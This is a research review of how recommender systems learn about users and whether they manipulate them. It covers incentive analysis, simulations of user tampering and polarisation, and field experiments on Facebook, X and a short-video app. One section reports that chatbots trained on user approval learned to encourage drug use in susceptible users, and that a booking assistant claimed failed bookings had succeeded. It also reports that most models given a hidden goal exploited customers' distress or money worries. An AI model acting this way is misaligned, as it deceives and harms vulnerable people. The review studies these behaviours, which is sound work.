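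New parents must account for more than half of that average. Since 21.5 per cent of the shoppers had moved, even a perfect ranking could find movers only 4.7 times as often as chance. The figure for new parents was therefore at least 5.9, so at least 30 per cent of the top-ranked shoppers had had a child, compared with 5 per cent of all shoppers.

This is an impressive result for a system that never saw the survey, but it is a fairly easy case, since new parents buy nappies. The purchases dated from the year of the event onwards, so the system detected the events rather than predicting them. The researchers left out other events, such as divorce and changing jobs, because too few people reported them or because purchases didn't change noticeably, and a divorce may leave little trace in a shopping record.

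Their results for age, gender and occupation on MovieLens were much weaker. They measured the probability that a random member of a group, such as students, ranks above a random non-member. Random guessing would give 0.5, and the two recommenders they tested reached 0.58 and 0.60. The language model had to guess from the features' names alone which ones went with being a student, because nobody had trained a probe. The low scores show how little these names reveal about demographics, and a trained probe might well extract more from the same embeddings.

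### Information that a recommender contains but doesn't use

A successful probe shows that information about a trait is present, but the recommender may not use it. Suppose the second number in every user's embedding differs between men and women, but the second number in every item's embedding is zero. A probe would predict gender perfectly from the user embeddings, but the difference could never affect a recommendation because the dot product multiplies it by zero.

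The gender signal is more likely a by-product of taste. If the women in a dataset watch more romances, a model that records only how much each person likes romances will reveal gender to some extent. In that case, the model uses the taste, and the probe detects its correlation with gender. The effect on recommendations may be the same either way, but a liking for romances is much weaker evidence that the system has learned something about the person beyond their choices.

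To find out whether a recommender uses a feature, researchers can change the feature and see what happens to the recommendations. Klenitskiy and colleagues paused a model partway through its calculation, turned one feature up or down, rebuilt the model's internal numbers from the altered features and let the calculation finish. This reliably changed how often the corresponding kind of item was recommended, so the model was using those features. They suggest giving users an "equalizer" to make their music more relaxing or more energetic. Users would adjust it to suit their own mood, so the model would only have to supply knowledge of the music.

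In *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026) tried a similar intervention on something closer to a personal trait. They trained a recommender on Amazon Fashion and split its product embeddings into 50 features, six of which responded to women's clothes and shoes. Multiplying those six by 1.5 raised the share of women's products in the recommendations from 53 to 54 per cent, and halving them instead lowered it to 52 per cent.

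The test covered 50 users with 50 recommendations each, so one percentage point is 25 of the 2,500 recommendations. The changes went in the expected direction, and turning the features down produced fewer bras and more jeans. But with an effect this small, most of the difference between what men and women see probably comes from elsewhere in the model. The paper concludes that the features encode preferences for particular kinds of women's clothing rather than a general label for gender. That fits the method, since the autoencoder split up embeddings of products, not people.

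Conversely, a recommender may use information that the autoencoder misses. Wang and colleagues measured how much their features left out by running each recommender on the rebuilt numbers instead of the originals. SASRec's ranking accuracy fell by about 9 per cent on groceries and 24 per cent on music. The features lacked some of the information SASRec used to rank music, so a list of features doesn't cover everything the model has learned about its users.

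Kozaczuk and colleagues cite a finding that casts doubt on sparse autoencoders. In language models, one with random, frozen directions can do as well as a fully trained one. To check their own method, they simulated purchase histories for 100,000 shoppers, each a mixture of a few of 75 known types, and trained a transformer recommender on the histories. The autoencoder recovered 73 of the 75 types. But the simulation built in the method's assumption that each shopper is a mixture of types, which may not be true of real people.

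### Mood and personality

Research on recommenders and psychology mostly concerns systems whose designers built psychology into them. *Psychology-informed Recommender Systems* (Lex, Kowald and colleagues, 2021) surveys three kinds, which draw on theories of cognition, on personality and on emotion. An emotion-aware system might combine clicks, viewing times and reviews with what users say about their feelings. In an example from *A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems* (2025), it could then suggest nostalgic films when someone feels lonely.

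This work is poor evidence about ordinary feeds, because giving a system a variable for loneliness doesn't show whether training for engagement would have produced one. It does show that designers expected such states to help, as the prediction argument in the previous section would suggest. Some of it also anticipates the strongest claim about learning psychology. Lex and colleagues describe work from the early 2000s on the idea that the first few items in a sequence affect a person's mood, which then affects how they respond to later ones.

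*PsyBer-Agent* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a process in equations. It simulates users so that companies can test recommenders without experimenting on real people. Each simulated user has three states, all between 0 and 1: mental energy, emotional satisfaction, and how well the content fits the person's self-image. After every item, emotional satisfaction moves 35 per cent of the way towards a target that depends on the item. If it is at 0.4 and the target is 0.8, it rises to 0.54.

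Zhang and colleagues chose these rules and say that the three states are not validated measures of psychology. A recommender trained on such users could learn to predict and steer their moods very well, but those moods would be the designers' assumptions.

*SimUSER* (2025) reports some direct evidence on personality. In one experiment, a system built on a language model estimated people's Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) from the films they had watched. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.279 with 10 films and 0.155 with 50.

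Whether an error of 0.155 is good depends on how much people's scores vary. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, guessing the average for everyone gives almost the same error, 0.16. If the scores are spread evenly over the whole scale, guessing 0.5 for everyone gives an error of 0.25, which is still better than the estimates from 10 films. The improvement with longer histories might mean that films reveal personality, or only that the system's estimates are less erratic with more data.

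Even a much better result would be evidence about the language model, which can draw on its training text about films and the people who like them. A recommender trained only on ID numbers lacks that background. This distinction may matter less as platforms build language models into their recommenders. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026) prints instructions for a language model to group the videos a person has watched and describe the person's interests, with reasons. The instructions don't cover mood or character, but a company that wanted descriptions of those would only need to change the instructions. A conventional recommender would have to learn them in training.

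The lack of mood features in the autoencoder studies is weak evidence that commercial feeds have none. MovieLens holds about 166 ratings per person, and the recommenders trained on it used at most which films people rated and in what order. Such data clearly shows someone's taste in films but hardly shows their mood on a particular evening. A short-video app can also record how fast someone swipes and which videos they abandon after two seconds. These are far better traces of mood, so the same methods might find much more there.

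### How well the learned patterns carry over

If a recommender had learned something deep about people, we might expect it to keep working for new users and in later years. The Amazon benchmark from Goel and colleagues tests both. The researchers trained several models on data from before 2020 and checked how often the next item was among a model's top ten suggestions. These are the best scores in each setting:

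| | Before the 2020 cut-off | After the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Users in the training data | 34% | 6% |
| New users | 26% | 7% |

The models performed fairly well on people outside their training data when tested on the same period, but badly on people in their training data when tested on a slightly later period. This suggests that they had mainly learned which products went together in the years they were trained on.

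Goel and colleagues attribute the drop to the ID numbers. A product from a new brand has an ID that the model wasn't trained on, so the model can't connect it to similar products. Even a perfect measure of the customer's personality wouldn't help with such an item. The drop therefore shows that what the model learned is tied to particular items, but it doesn't show whether the model also represents something more lasting about the person. To find out, researchers would have to test whether people's embeddings still predict their later choices among products that the model was trained on.

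General knowledge about people doesn't seem to be enough either. Goel and colleagues also gave purchase histories to three language models, which wrote search queries for what each person might want next. The right item appeared among the top 100 results at most 3.5 per cent of the time.

Reviews also record much less than a feed's logs do, with an average of nine per user in this dataset. And to hold someone's attention on a given night, a platform's model only has to predict well what they will watch that night. The platform can keep retraining it on fresh data, so what it learns doesn't have to stay accurate for years.

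## When a recommender gains by changing its users

A recommender can raise engagement by learning what people want, or by changing what they want so that later recommendations get more engagement. Suppose an app can show a safe item, which earns an average of 0.5 clicks per step, or a provocative one, which earns only 0.2 but leaves the user more excitable, so that every later step earns 0.7. Over ten steps, showing only safe items earns 5.0 clicks, while showing the provocative item once, at the start, earns 0.2 + 9 × 0.7 = 6.5.

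Provocation gets more clicks than safe items over three steps (1.6 against 1.5) or more, but fewer over two (0.9 against 1.0). A myopic recommender never chooses the provocative item, because it compares only the immediate clicks, 0.2 against 0.5. For a long-horizon recommender with no fixed end, the choice depends on γ, which sets how much future clicks count. Safe items have a total value of 0.5 / (1 − γ) and provocation has 0.2 + 0.7γ / (1 − γ), so the recommender chooses provocation whenever γ is above 0.6.

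### Instrumental control incentives

In the example, the recommendation changes the user's opinion or mood, which then affects later clicks. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a test for such causal chains. The test uses a diagram with an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly affects. In the diagram for a feed, one arrow runs straight from the recommendation to clicks, because some posts attract more clicks than others. A second route runs from the recommendation to the user's opinion and then to clicks.

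A system has an *instrumental control incentive* on the user's opinion if it can affect its reward by changing that opinion. To check, we keep the best possible recommendation but suppose the user has the opinion they would have had after some other recommendation. If the expected reward changes, the incentive exists. In the ten-step example, the best first choice is the provocative item, worth 6.5 clicks in all. A user who saw it but had the opinion they would have had after a safe item would give 0.2 + 9 × 0.5 = 4.7 clicks, so the other 1.8 come from the difference in opinion.

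Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows such an incentive on a variable exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision, through that variable, to the reward. An engineer can therefore rule out some incentives without knowing any numbers. A feed may ruin people's sleep, but if sleep had no effect on clicks, the system would have no incentive to ruin it. Similarly, a myopic recommender whose reward counts only the click on the present item has no incentive to change the user's opinion if the opinion changes after that click, because no path leads through the opinion to the reward.

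The diagram cannot show how strong an incentive is or whether acting on it is worthwhile. In the example, the safe item is the best first choice over two steps. A user who saw the safe item but had the provoked opinion would give 1.2 clicks instead of 1.0, so the incentive exists by this definition, even though provoking the user loses more clicks than it gains.

### Incentives that training hides or reveals

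*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies which training methods lead a system to act on such incentives. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is the paper's term for a change in a system's future inputs caused by its own outputs. A feed judged on how accurately it predicts clicks can improve its score by predicting better, making its users more predictable, or driving away the unpredictable ones. Such shifts can also be desirable, as when a collision alarm prevents collisions and so has fewer to predict.

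Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner that would pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and *hidden* from one that would not. It is *pursued* if the learner actually behaves that way. In the ten-step example, the incentive to provoke is present but hidden from a myopic recommender. Even a long-horizon recommender might not pursue it, for instance because it has too little data to detect the effect.

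A very small prediction task, called a unit test, is designed to tell hidden incentives from revealed ones. At each step the learner guesses two numbers, both drawn at random around zero, so the best guess for each at that step is zero. But if its guess for the second number is above 0.5, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, guessing zero for both gives an average squared error of 2 per step. Always guessing just over 0.5 for the second number raises the error on that number from 1 to about 1.25 but removes the error on the first, so the total falls to about 1.25. A learner passes the test if it keeps guessing zero.

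Plain gradient descent passed the test. It adjusts the guess to reduce the error at the present step and does not account for a benefit that arrives one step later. Any guess above zero increases the present error, so gradient descent lowers the guess.

*Population-based training* often failed. This method trains many learners in parallel with gradient descent and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. If one learner's second guess is above 0.5 by chance, its total error is lower than the others', so the method copies it. The high guess can spread this way without any individual learner having to learn that it reduces total error. Failures were more common with larger populations, which are more likely to contain such a learner, and with shorter intervals, which make copying more frequent.

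A second test showed that setting γ to zero doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour either. Learners repeatedly chose between cooperating and defecting, each playing against its own previous choice. Defecting earned half a point more immediately but reduced the next step's reward by a full point. One learner used Q-learning, which estimates from experience how much reward follows each action in each situation. With γ at zero and no population, it should always have defected, but it mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs. It usually repeated its last action, so its data mostly paired cooperation with the good conditions that earlier cooperation had created. It then attributed the resulting reward to the current action. This result required carefully chosen starting conditions.

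They then simulated a news feed with ten types of reader and ten types of article. They built in two effects on readers. Showing a topic at the top always increased a reader's interest in it, and readers came back more often if the top article interested them. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, and readers' interests changed faster and further. When they compared recommenders of equal accuracy, however, the extra change appeared only among those that were right more than 60 per cent of the time. The experiment shows only that selection among models can amplify the built-in effects.

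Platforms' live tests, such as Kuaishou's week-long test of ECHO, also select among models. In the opening example, a ten-step test would favour a version that provokes users, while a two-step test would reject it. This requires the same users to stay with the same version, so that the version that provoked them also gets the later clicks. (Context swapping, a remedy that Krueger and colleagues propose, breaks this link by moving learners between environments.)

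The pressure is probably much weaker than in the unit test, because a platform compares one new model with the existing one, while the unit test selects from a population of hundreds. But a platform that repeats such comparisons for years can accumulate small changes that no engineer intended, even if every model it trains is myopic.

### User tampering in a simulated feed

A recommender trained on long-run engagement can find such strategies without an outer loop. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) use *user tampering* to mean changing a user's opinions or tastes to increase later engagement. They define it by comparing the recommender with the one that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on people's preferences. If the two would ever recommend different things in the same situation, the real one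 is exploiting user tampering.

In their simulation, a Q-learning recommender shows a user 30 political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. It can observe how many posts from each source it has shown and how many the user clicked, but not the user's opinions. It trained on five users, who start with these probabilities of clicking:

| User | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
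|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The simulation has one rule for how users change. Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, their probability of clicking left-wing posts is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, and the same holds in reverse for right-wing users. The probability cannot exceed 0.75, and centrists don't change.

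With left-wing users, the trained recommender went through three phases. For roughly the first quarter of the session it showed mainly centrist and left-wing posts, and the clicks indicated which way the user leaned. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing posts, which these users rarely clicked. For the second half it showed mainly left-wing posts, which they now clicked much more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and with the centrist user it followed the user's initial preferences. It went through the same phases with four users who were not part of the training.

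Whether this increases total clicks depends on how strongly people react. Showing the strong left user only left-wing posts would yield about 12 clicks. If each right-wing post raised the user's probability of clicking left-wing posts by 10 per cent, seven of them would bring it to the 0.75 limit, and the session would yield 7 × 0.1 + 23 × 0.75, or about 18 clicks. But showing a right-wing post instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 clicks at that step. If the effect were smaller than about 2.6 per cent per post, even one right-wing post would lose more clicks than it gained over 30 steps.

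Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a simple alternative that picked sources at random for the first ten posts and then stuck with whichever had done best. It earned a similar number of clicks, so they conclude that the training settled on tampering even though a safer policy was nearly as good. But this comparison understates the value of tampering. About three of the ten random posts come from the opposing side, so the alternative also benefits from some polarisation.

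For its three sources, this recommender meets the strongest of the three claims about learning psychology, because its strategy works only if it reflects how users change in response to what they see. However, it learned a rule that the researchers had assumed. They describe the rule as a greatly simplified version of a 2018 finding by Bail and colleagues that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation. That study concerned what can happen to some people over a period of exposure, whereas in the simulation every partisan reacts to every opposing post.

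Later simulations have not tested this assumption, and some make a different one. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, drew on a model in which content can either attract or repel people's opinions, and trained recommenders with rewards for polarising or depolarising users. In Krueger and colleagues' news feed, seeing a topic always made people more interested in it. Under that rule, showing right-wing posts to left-wing users would make them more interested in such posts, so the three-phase strategy would fail. The simulations show that a learner can exploit whatever response the designers build in, but they give no evidence about how real people respond.

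### Users who resist

The simulated users in these experiments never notice that the recommender is changing them. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models users who notice and respond. Each user has an opinion between −1 and 1. After a click, the new opinion is a weighted average of the user's original opinion, their friends' opinions and the recommended content. Without a click, the average excludes the content. Whenever a *reactive* user's opinion has moved too far from their original one, they cut their probability of clicking by a fixed factor.

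Suppose each user's original opinion has a weight of 0.5, friends' opinions 0.3 and the recommended content 0.2. Everyone starts at 0, and the feed keeps recommending content at 1. If everyone clicks every time, their opinions settle at about 0.29. Suppose instead that one user will tolerate a shift of at most 0.2. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that such a user's probability of clicking eventually falls to zero. The user's opinion then settles at about 0.11 rather than 0, because the friends still click and pass on some of the feed's influence. In the model, a user with no friends would return to 0.

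This protection deprives the user of content they would have enjoyed. The model also relies on the assumption that people can tell how far their opinions have moved, but someone whose views have changed gradually may not clearly remember the old ones.

Resistance also changes which strategy gets the recommender the most clicks, although Mollabagher and Naghizadeh did not study a recommender that plans ahead. Suppose that in the opening example some users notice the provocation and halve their later clicking, from 0.7 to 0.35 per step. Provoking everyone then increases total clicks over ten steps only if fewer than about 48 per cent of users resist. A recommender that can tell the two groups apart gets more clicks by provoking only those who won't notice, so it has an incentive to detect who is susceptible.

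### Language models trained on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found this kind of targeting in chatbots, which companies can train on the same sort of signal as recommenders. They had language models play users who gave a chatbot thumbs up or thumbs down, trained the chatbot on those ratings, and repeated the process with the new version. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training.

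In one setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as going back to drugs. Some had background descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and these users rewarded it for encouraging them. The rest were independent-minded and gave more sensible ratings. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage them and to give everyone else appropriate advice. It still did so when the susceptible users' descriptions did not mention that they were gullible.

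Such a small minority is enough because treating it differently raises overall approval. Suppose 2 per cent of users are susceptible, and honest advice wins approval from 70 per cent of ordinary users and 30 per cent of susceptible ones, while encouragement wins approval from 10 per cent and 90 per cent respectively. Encouraging everyone would earn 11.6 per cent approval overall, being honest with everyone would earn 69.2 per cent, and encouraging only the susceptible users would earn 70.4 per cent. The last gain is small, but training favours it for the same reason that it favoured distinguishing tired users from alert ones.

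The therapy conversations had only one reply, so the chatbot was myopic. It exploited a weakness users already had and gained nothing from making anyone more susceptible. Another setting came closer to user tampering. Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who tried it had a good experience and gave better ratings later in the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic. They also trained over as many as ten steps, but the training was too unstable to produce clearly more harmful behaviour than training over one or two steps.

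The usual safeguards worked only partly. Mixing in safety examples did little to make the therapy chatbot safer, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Removing conversations that a second model judged harmful worked better in some settings. In another, it stopped a booking assistant from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead. On public benchmarks for flattery and toxic language, there was no difference between the original model and the therapy chatbot trained on users of whom 2 per cent were susceptible.

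Later work shows that many current models will exploit a person's vulnerability when given a reason to. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 language models the role of a company's chat assistant, with a hidden instruction to steer customers towards an option the model would not otherwise recommend. Fourteen followed the instruction, and twelve used customers' distress or money worries to do it. One airline assistant cited a customer's lack of money as a reason to take a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund.

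The researchers compared each vulnerable customer with one who said the opposite, for example that money was not an issue. Among the nine open models, the hidden goal raised the rate of exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more for customers short of money than for their counterparts, and by 6.7 points more for anxious customers. The increase was no larger for customers who said they had nobody to talk to, and slightly smaller for those who said they knew little about the subject. One of the newest models, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed the hidden goal in at most 2.1 per cent of replies. These models received their goal in an instruction, so the experiment shows that they can target vulnerable people, but it does not show that training on feedback would teach them to do so.

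Williams and colleagues' main result also depends on simulated users. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that simulated users were more sycophantic than the chatbots they talked to, while human users were less sycophantic than the chatbots. Training on simulated approval may therefore make flattery and encouragement look more rewarding than they would be with real users. The argument requires only a small minority of real people to respond as the simulated users did, which is plausible, but none of the experiments discussed here measured how many do.

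*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measured how often models used manipulative tactics and, separately, how much they changed people, in experiments with participants in the United States, Britain and India. Jiang, Li and colleagues found that models that used these tactics more often did not reliably change people more.

### Feedback loops without an incentive

A recommender can also shift its users' interests without being rewarded for the change. Suppose someone clicks 50 per cent of football videos and 48 per cent of cooking videos, and each video they see raises their interest in its topic by one percentage point. A myopic recommender, which counts only the next click, shows football because 50 is more than 48. After ten videos the figures are 60 and 48, and cooking has little chance of appearing again. The recommender never gave up a click now to get more later,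 and it would have made the same first choice if the user's interests had been fixed.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues analysed loops of this kind in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019). In their simulation, a user's interest in a reinforcing item rises by a small step after a click and falls by the same step if the user ignores it, with the step size set separately for each item. If the step is 0.01, interest rises by an average of 0.002 per showing when the user has a 60 per cent chance of clicking, and falls by the same amount when the chance is 40 per cent. Interest therefore tends to move further in whichever direction it already leans, and the researchers proved that under fairly mild conditions it grows without limit if the item keeps appearing.

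The simulation compared five recommenders over 5,000 steps. One had exact data on the user's current interests and always showed the five items that interested the user most, ignoring any later effects. The user's interests soon narrowed to a handful of items. Two standard learning algorithms, which had to infer the interests from clicks, narrowed them more slowly, and random recommendations did so most slowly. The narrowing was fastest with a recommender that chose the items with the strongest reinforcing effect, a strategy that also maximised long-term engagement. In this simulation, optimising for the long term sped up the narrowing, but accurate predictions were enough to cause it.

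*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) tried to remove the incentive to change users. It used Krueger and colleagues' simulated news feed to test training that gives no credit for effects that pass through users' preferences. This slowed the drift in preferences but did not stop it, because an accurate recommender still shows people the same topics repeatedly.

All of this assumes that exposure reinforces interest, but people also get bored. If someone tired of football after ten videos, a myopic recommender would switch to cooking as soon as their clicks dropped. When exposure does reinforce interest, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues found that even random recommendations eventually push interest to extremes if the stock of items is fixed. They propose limiting how often any one item or category appears, which requires a steady supply of new ones.

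## Whether feeds change or manipulate real users

Simulated users change however their designers decide, so only experiments on people can show how feeds affect real users. These experiments have found that feeds can shift feelings and political opinions, mostly by small amounts. None has shown that a deployed recommender influences people because the change increases engagement.

### What would count as manipulation

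*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes four criteria used in definitions of manipulation: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

The *incentive* criterion is familiar from the previous section: influencing people would raise the recommender's reward, though the recommender may never act on that.

A system has *intent* to cause an effect if its behaviour comes from something like planning how the effect will serve its objective. Intent in this sense doesn't require a mind. One proposed test is whether the system would behave differently if its actions had different consequences. Suppose a feed shows a lonely man videos about heartbreak, and he comes back more often as a result. His return looks like the purpose if the feed would drop those videos once they stopped bringing him back, but like a side effect if it would keep showing them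 as long as he clicked.

*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues use it to distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion. People know about the influence in both persuasion and coercion, but accept it only in persuasion. Few people understand how their feed works, so almost any feed is covert to some degree. Nobody has settled how much ignorance the definition should require.

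*Harm* is the most contentious criterion. One approach is to judge whether the person would have been better off without the system's action, but it isn't obvious what to compare with. The alternative could be a chronological feed, a random one, a competitor's or none at all, and the choice might change whether a feed looks harmful. People also disagree about which changes in belief are harmful.

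An effect on users doesn't by itself show manipulation. A weather forecast changes how many people carry umbrellas, and a good news feed changes what its readers believe. The first section defines manipulation as covert influence toward ends that people would not endorse, which is a kind of harm. Whether a recommender manipulates users in order to raise engagement is a separate question about incentive and intent.

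Even a myopic recommender could manipulate people by promoting sensational or infuriating posts because people react to them. Carroll and colleagues think it plausible that rankers have learned to recognise and promote such posts. Platforms have had to add separate rules to demote clickbait and angry content.

### What engagement ranking selects

If engagement ranking exploits reactions people don't endorse, it should select posts they say they don't want. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets in the ranked timeline and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then judged all the tweets in random order.

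The researchers report differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much the answers vary among the chronological tweets. The ranked tweets came across as angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations, and as more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24. Reading them also left people feeling worse about the other side, by 0.17. Participants wanted to see the ranked tweets slightly more overall (0.06), but they wanted to see the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones (−0.18).

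For political content, the ranking therefore favoured tweets that users valued less. This is the best evidence here that engagement ranking exploits tendencies that people would rather not have exploited, though the gap is modest and doesn't extend to tweets in general.

A platform that ranked posts by what its users say they want might show them less anger but also fewer opposing views. Milli and colleagues re-sorted about twenty tweets per person by what that person said they wanted to see. The top ten were less angry and less partisan, but mainly because tweets from the other side had disappeared. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

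The audit captured one moment. It recorded how people felt after each tweet, and those feelings may have faded within the hour.

### Experiments that switch ranking on or off

In the largest early test of lasting effects, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones during the 2020 US election. According to the summary in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), the change lowered engagement and substantially altered the political content people saw, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Related experiments that removed reshared posts, or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources, also found no effect on attitudes.

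Gauthier and colleagues suspected that switching a ranked feed off might not undo what it had already done. In 2023, X let its users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, and about a quarter of the participants in their experiment were already using the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned active American users to one feed or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In the end, 4,965 people completed the study. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between those who switched and those who stayed where they were:

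| | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Thought the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the differences in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second are. A small sample can't explain the lack of significant differences in the second column, which comes from about 3,760 people, compared with 1,206 for the first.

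The accounts people follow may explain this. People who were new to the ranked feed started following conservative activists while it was on, and posts from those accounts would keep appearing in a chronological feed. If Facebook's users had already chosen which accounts to follow under a ranked feed, switching it off for a few months would not have removed its influence on those choices.

The asymmetry may instead arise because people who had chosen the chronological feed differed from those who had not. They were older, better educated and more likely to use X for news. The asymmetry remained when the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they could not adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control.

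Neither switch changed which party people identified with or their *affective polarisation*, the gap between how warmly they feel towards their own party and towards the other. These loyalties are more settled than the opinions on current issues that the feed did change.

Compared with the chronological feed, the ranker showed 58 per cent fewer posts from news organisations and 27 per cent more from political activists. The posts it chose had nearly five times as many likes on average, so a system that only predicted clicks could have produced this mix if activists' posts attract more clicks. An owner who wanted to promote conservative views could also have produced it. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and since neither requires a ranker that is rewarded for changing people's political opinions, the result doesn't show that this one was.

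The evidence from YouTube is thinner. According to Gauthier and colleagues, earlier studies of its recommendations found little sign of *filter bubbles*, in which people see only views like their own. In experiments published in 2025, Liu and colleagues found that short exposure to filter-bubble recommendations had limited effects on polarisation.

### Experiments that rerank hostile posts

Switching between whole feeds changes many things at once. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) isolated one kind of content in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. Their browser extension used a language model to find posts on X that expressed hostility to political opponents or support for undemocratic practices. It moved these posts down the feed for one group and added more of them for another, and each group had its own control group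 with an unaltered feed. The experiment had 1,256 participants and lasted ten days, with no changes to anyone's feed during the first three.

Participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100 degrees. Ratings ended 2.1 degrees higher among people shown less of the hostile content and 2.5 degrees lower among those shown more. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the increase is 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero or almost twice the estimate. During the week, people who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger, by about 5 points out of 100, and less sadness, by nearly 4. These emotional differences were no longer significant in the final survey.

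About three quarters of the participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, even though they had agreed to have their feeds altered. Changes in ranking, whatever the reason for them, can evidently affect people's feelings without their noticing.

The experiment doesn't show that X's own ranking makes people more hostile, because both comparisons were with X's normal feed. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Engagement ranking might therefore increase exposure to hostility mainly by promoting politics in general.

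The 2024 preprint found no significant effect on engagement. The study appeared in *Science* in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. The Decoder's *study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* later reported that people with less hostile feeds spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes.

A much larger and longer experiment found a shift of similar size. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) compared the platforms' own feed rankings with five alternatives among 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X, for up to six months around the 2024 US election. One alternative moved compassionate or well-reasoned posts up and insults and outrage down. Another added news from a range of credible outlets.

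Across the five alternatives, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees. The researchers' overall index of polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, which would move the median person to about the 49th percentile if scores follow a bell curve. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence.

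Time on Facebook fell by about 22 seconds a day and on Reddit by 12 seconds, but time on X rose by 19 seconds. X's own ranking evidently did not maximise the time these people spent there, and X could show them less divisive content without reducing that time.

The participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, especially if they received extra news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest this is because unwelcome news and challenges to one's preconceptions are unpleasant. So the same change in ranking can make people less hostile but also less satisfied, and whether it harms them depends on which effect matters more.

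### A campaign that increased late-night use

The experiments so far changed what people saw, but they could not track how the recommender responded. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a case where the recommender's response may have mattered more than the original change. In 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms recruited 28 celebrities to record clips telling viewers to go to sleep. The platform raised these clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen tenth of its users, until each user had received one.

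Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the campaign, the first group used the app 14.75 per cent more between 1 and 5 a.m. and 2.18 per cent more overall. Their total use stayed about 1 per cent higher for six weeks after the campaign, and their late-night use was still 3.6 per cent higher after eight weeks.

Only 18.5 per cent of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2.3 per cent of the second. If the whole effect came from the extra 16 per cent who received one because of the boost, their late-night use rose by about 93 per cent, which is a very large effect for a single clip of under thirty seconds.

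The researchers think the clip's main effect was on the recommender. On their account, the system had shown some people so little celebrity content that it could not detect that they liked it. Watching the reminder gave the system new evidence of their tastes, and it then adjusted their feeds and held their attention longer. Two further findings fit this account. The kinds of video that gained most in the feed were those previously correlated with celebrity content, and the campaign had no effect on live-stream viewing, which lies outside the short-video recommender.

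The random assignment leaves little doubt that the campaign increased use, but the researchers inferred the explanation, because they could not observe the model being updated. The measured changes in the feed were also small. Games rose from 3.9 to about 4.1 per cent of recommendations, and celebrity entertainment from 2.03 to 2.06 per cent. Some of this shift could come from the extra late-night use, if people get different videos at 3 a.m. than at noon. Luo and colleagues suggest that the system also chose better videos within each category, since people watched a higher proportion of what it recommended in almost every category. They acknowledge that the celebrities might simply have made people fonder of the app.

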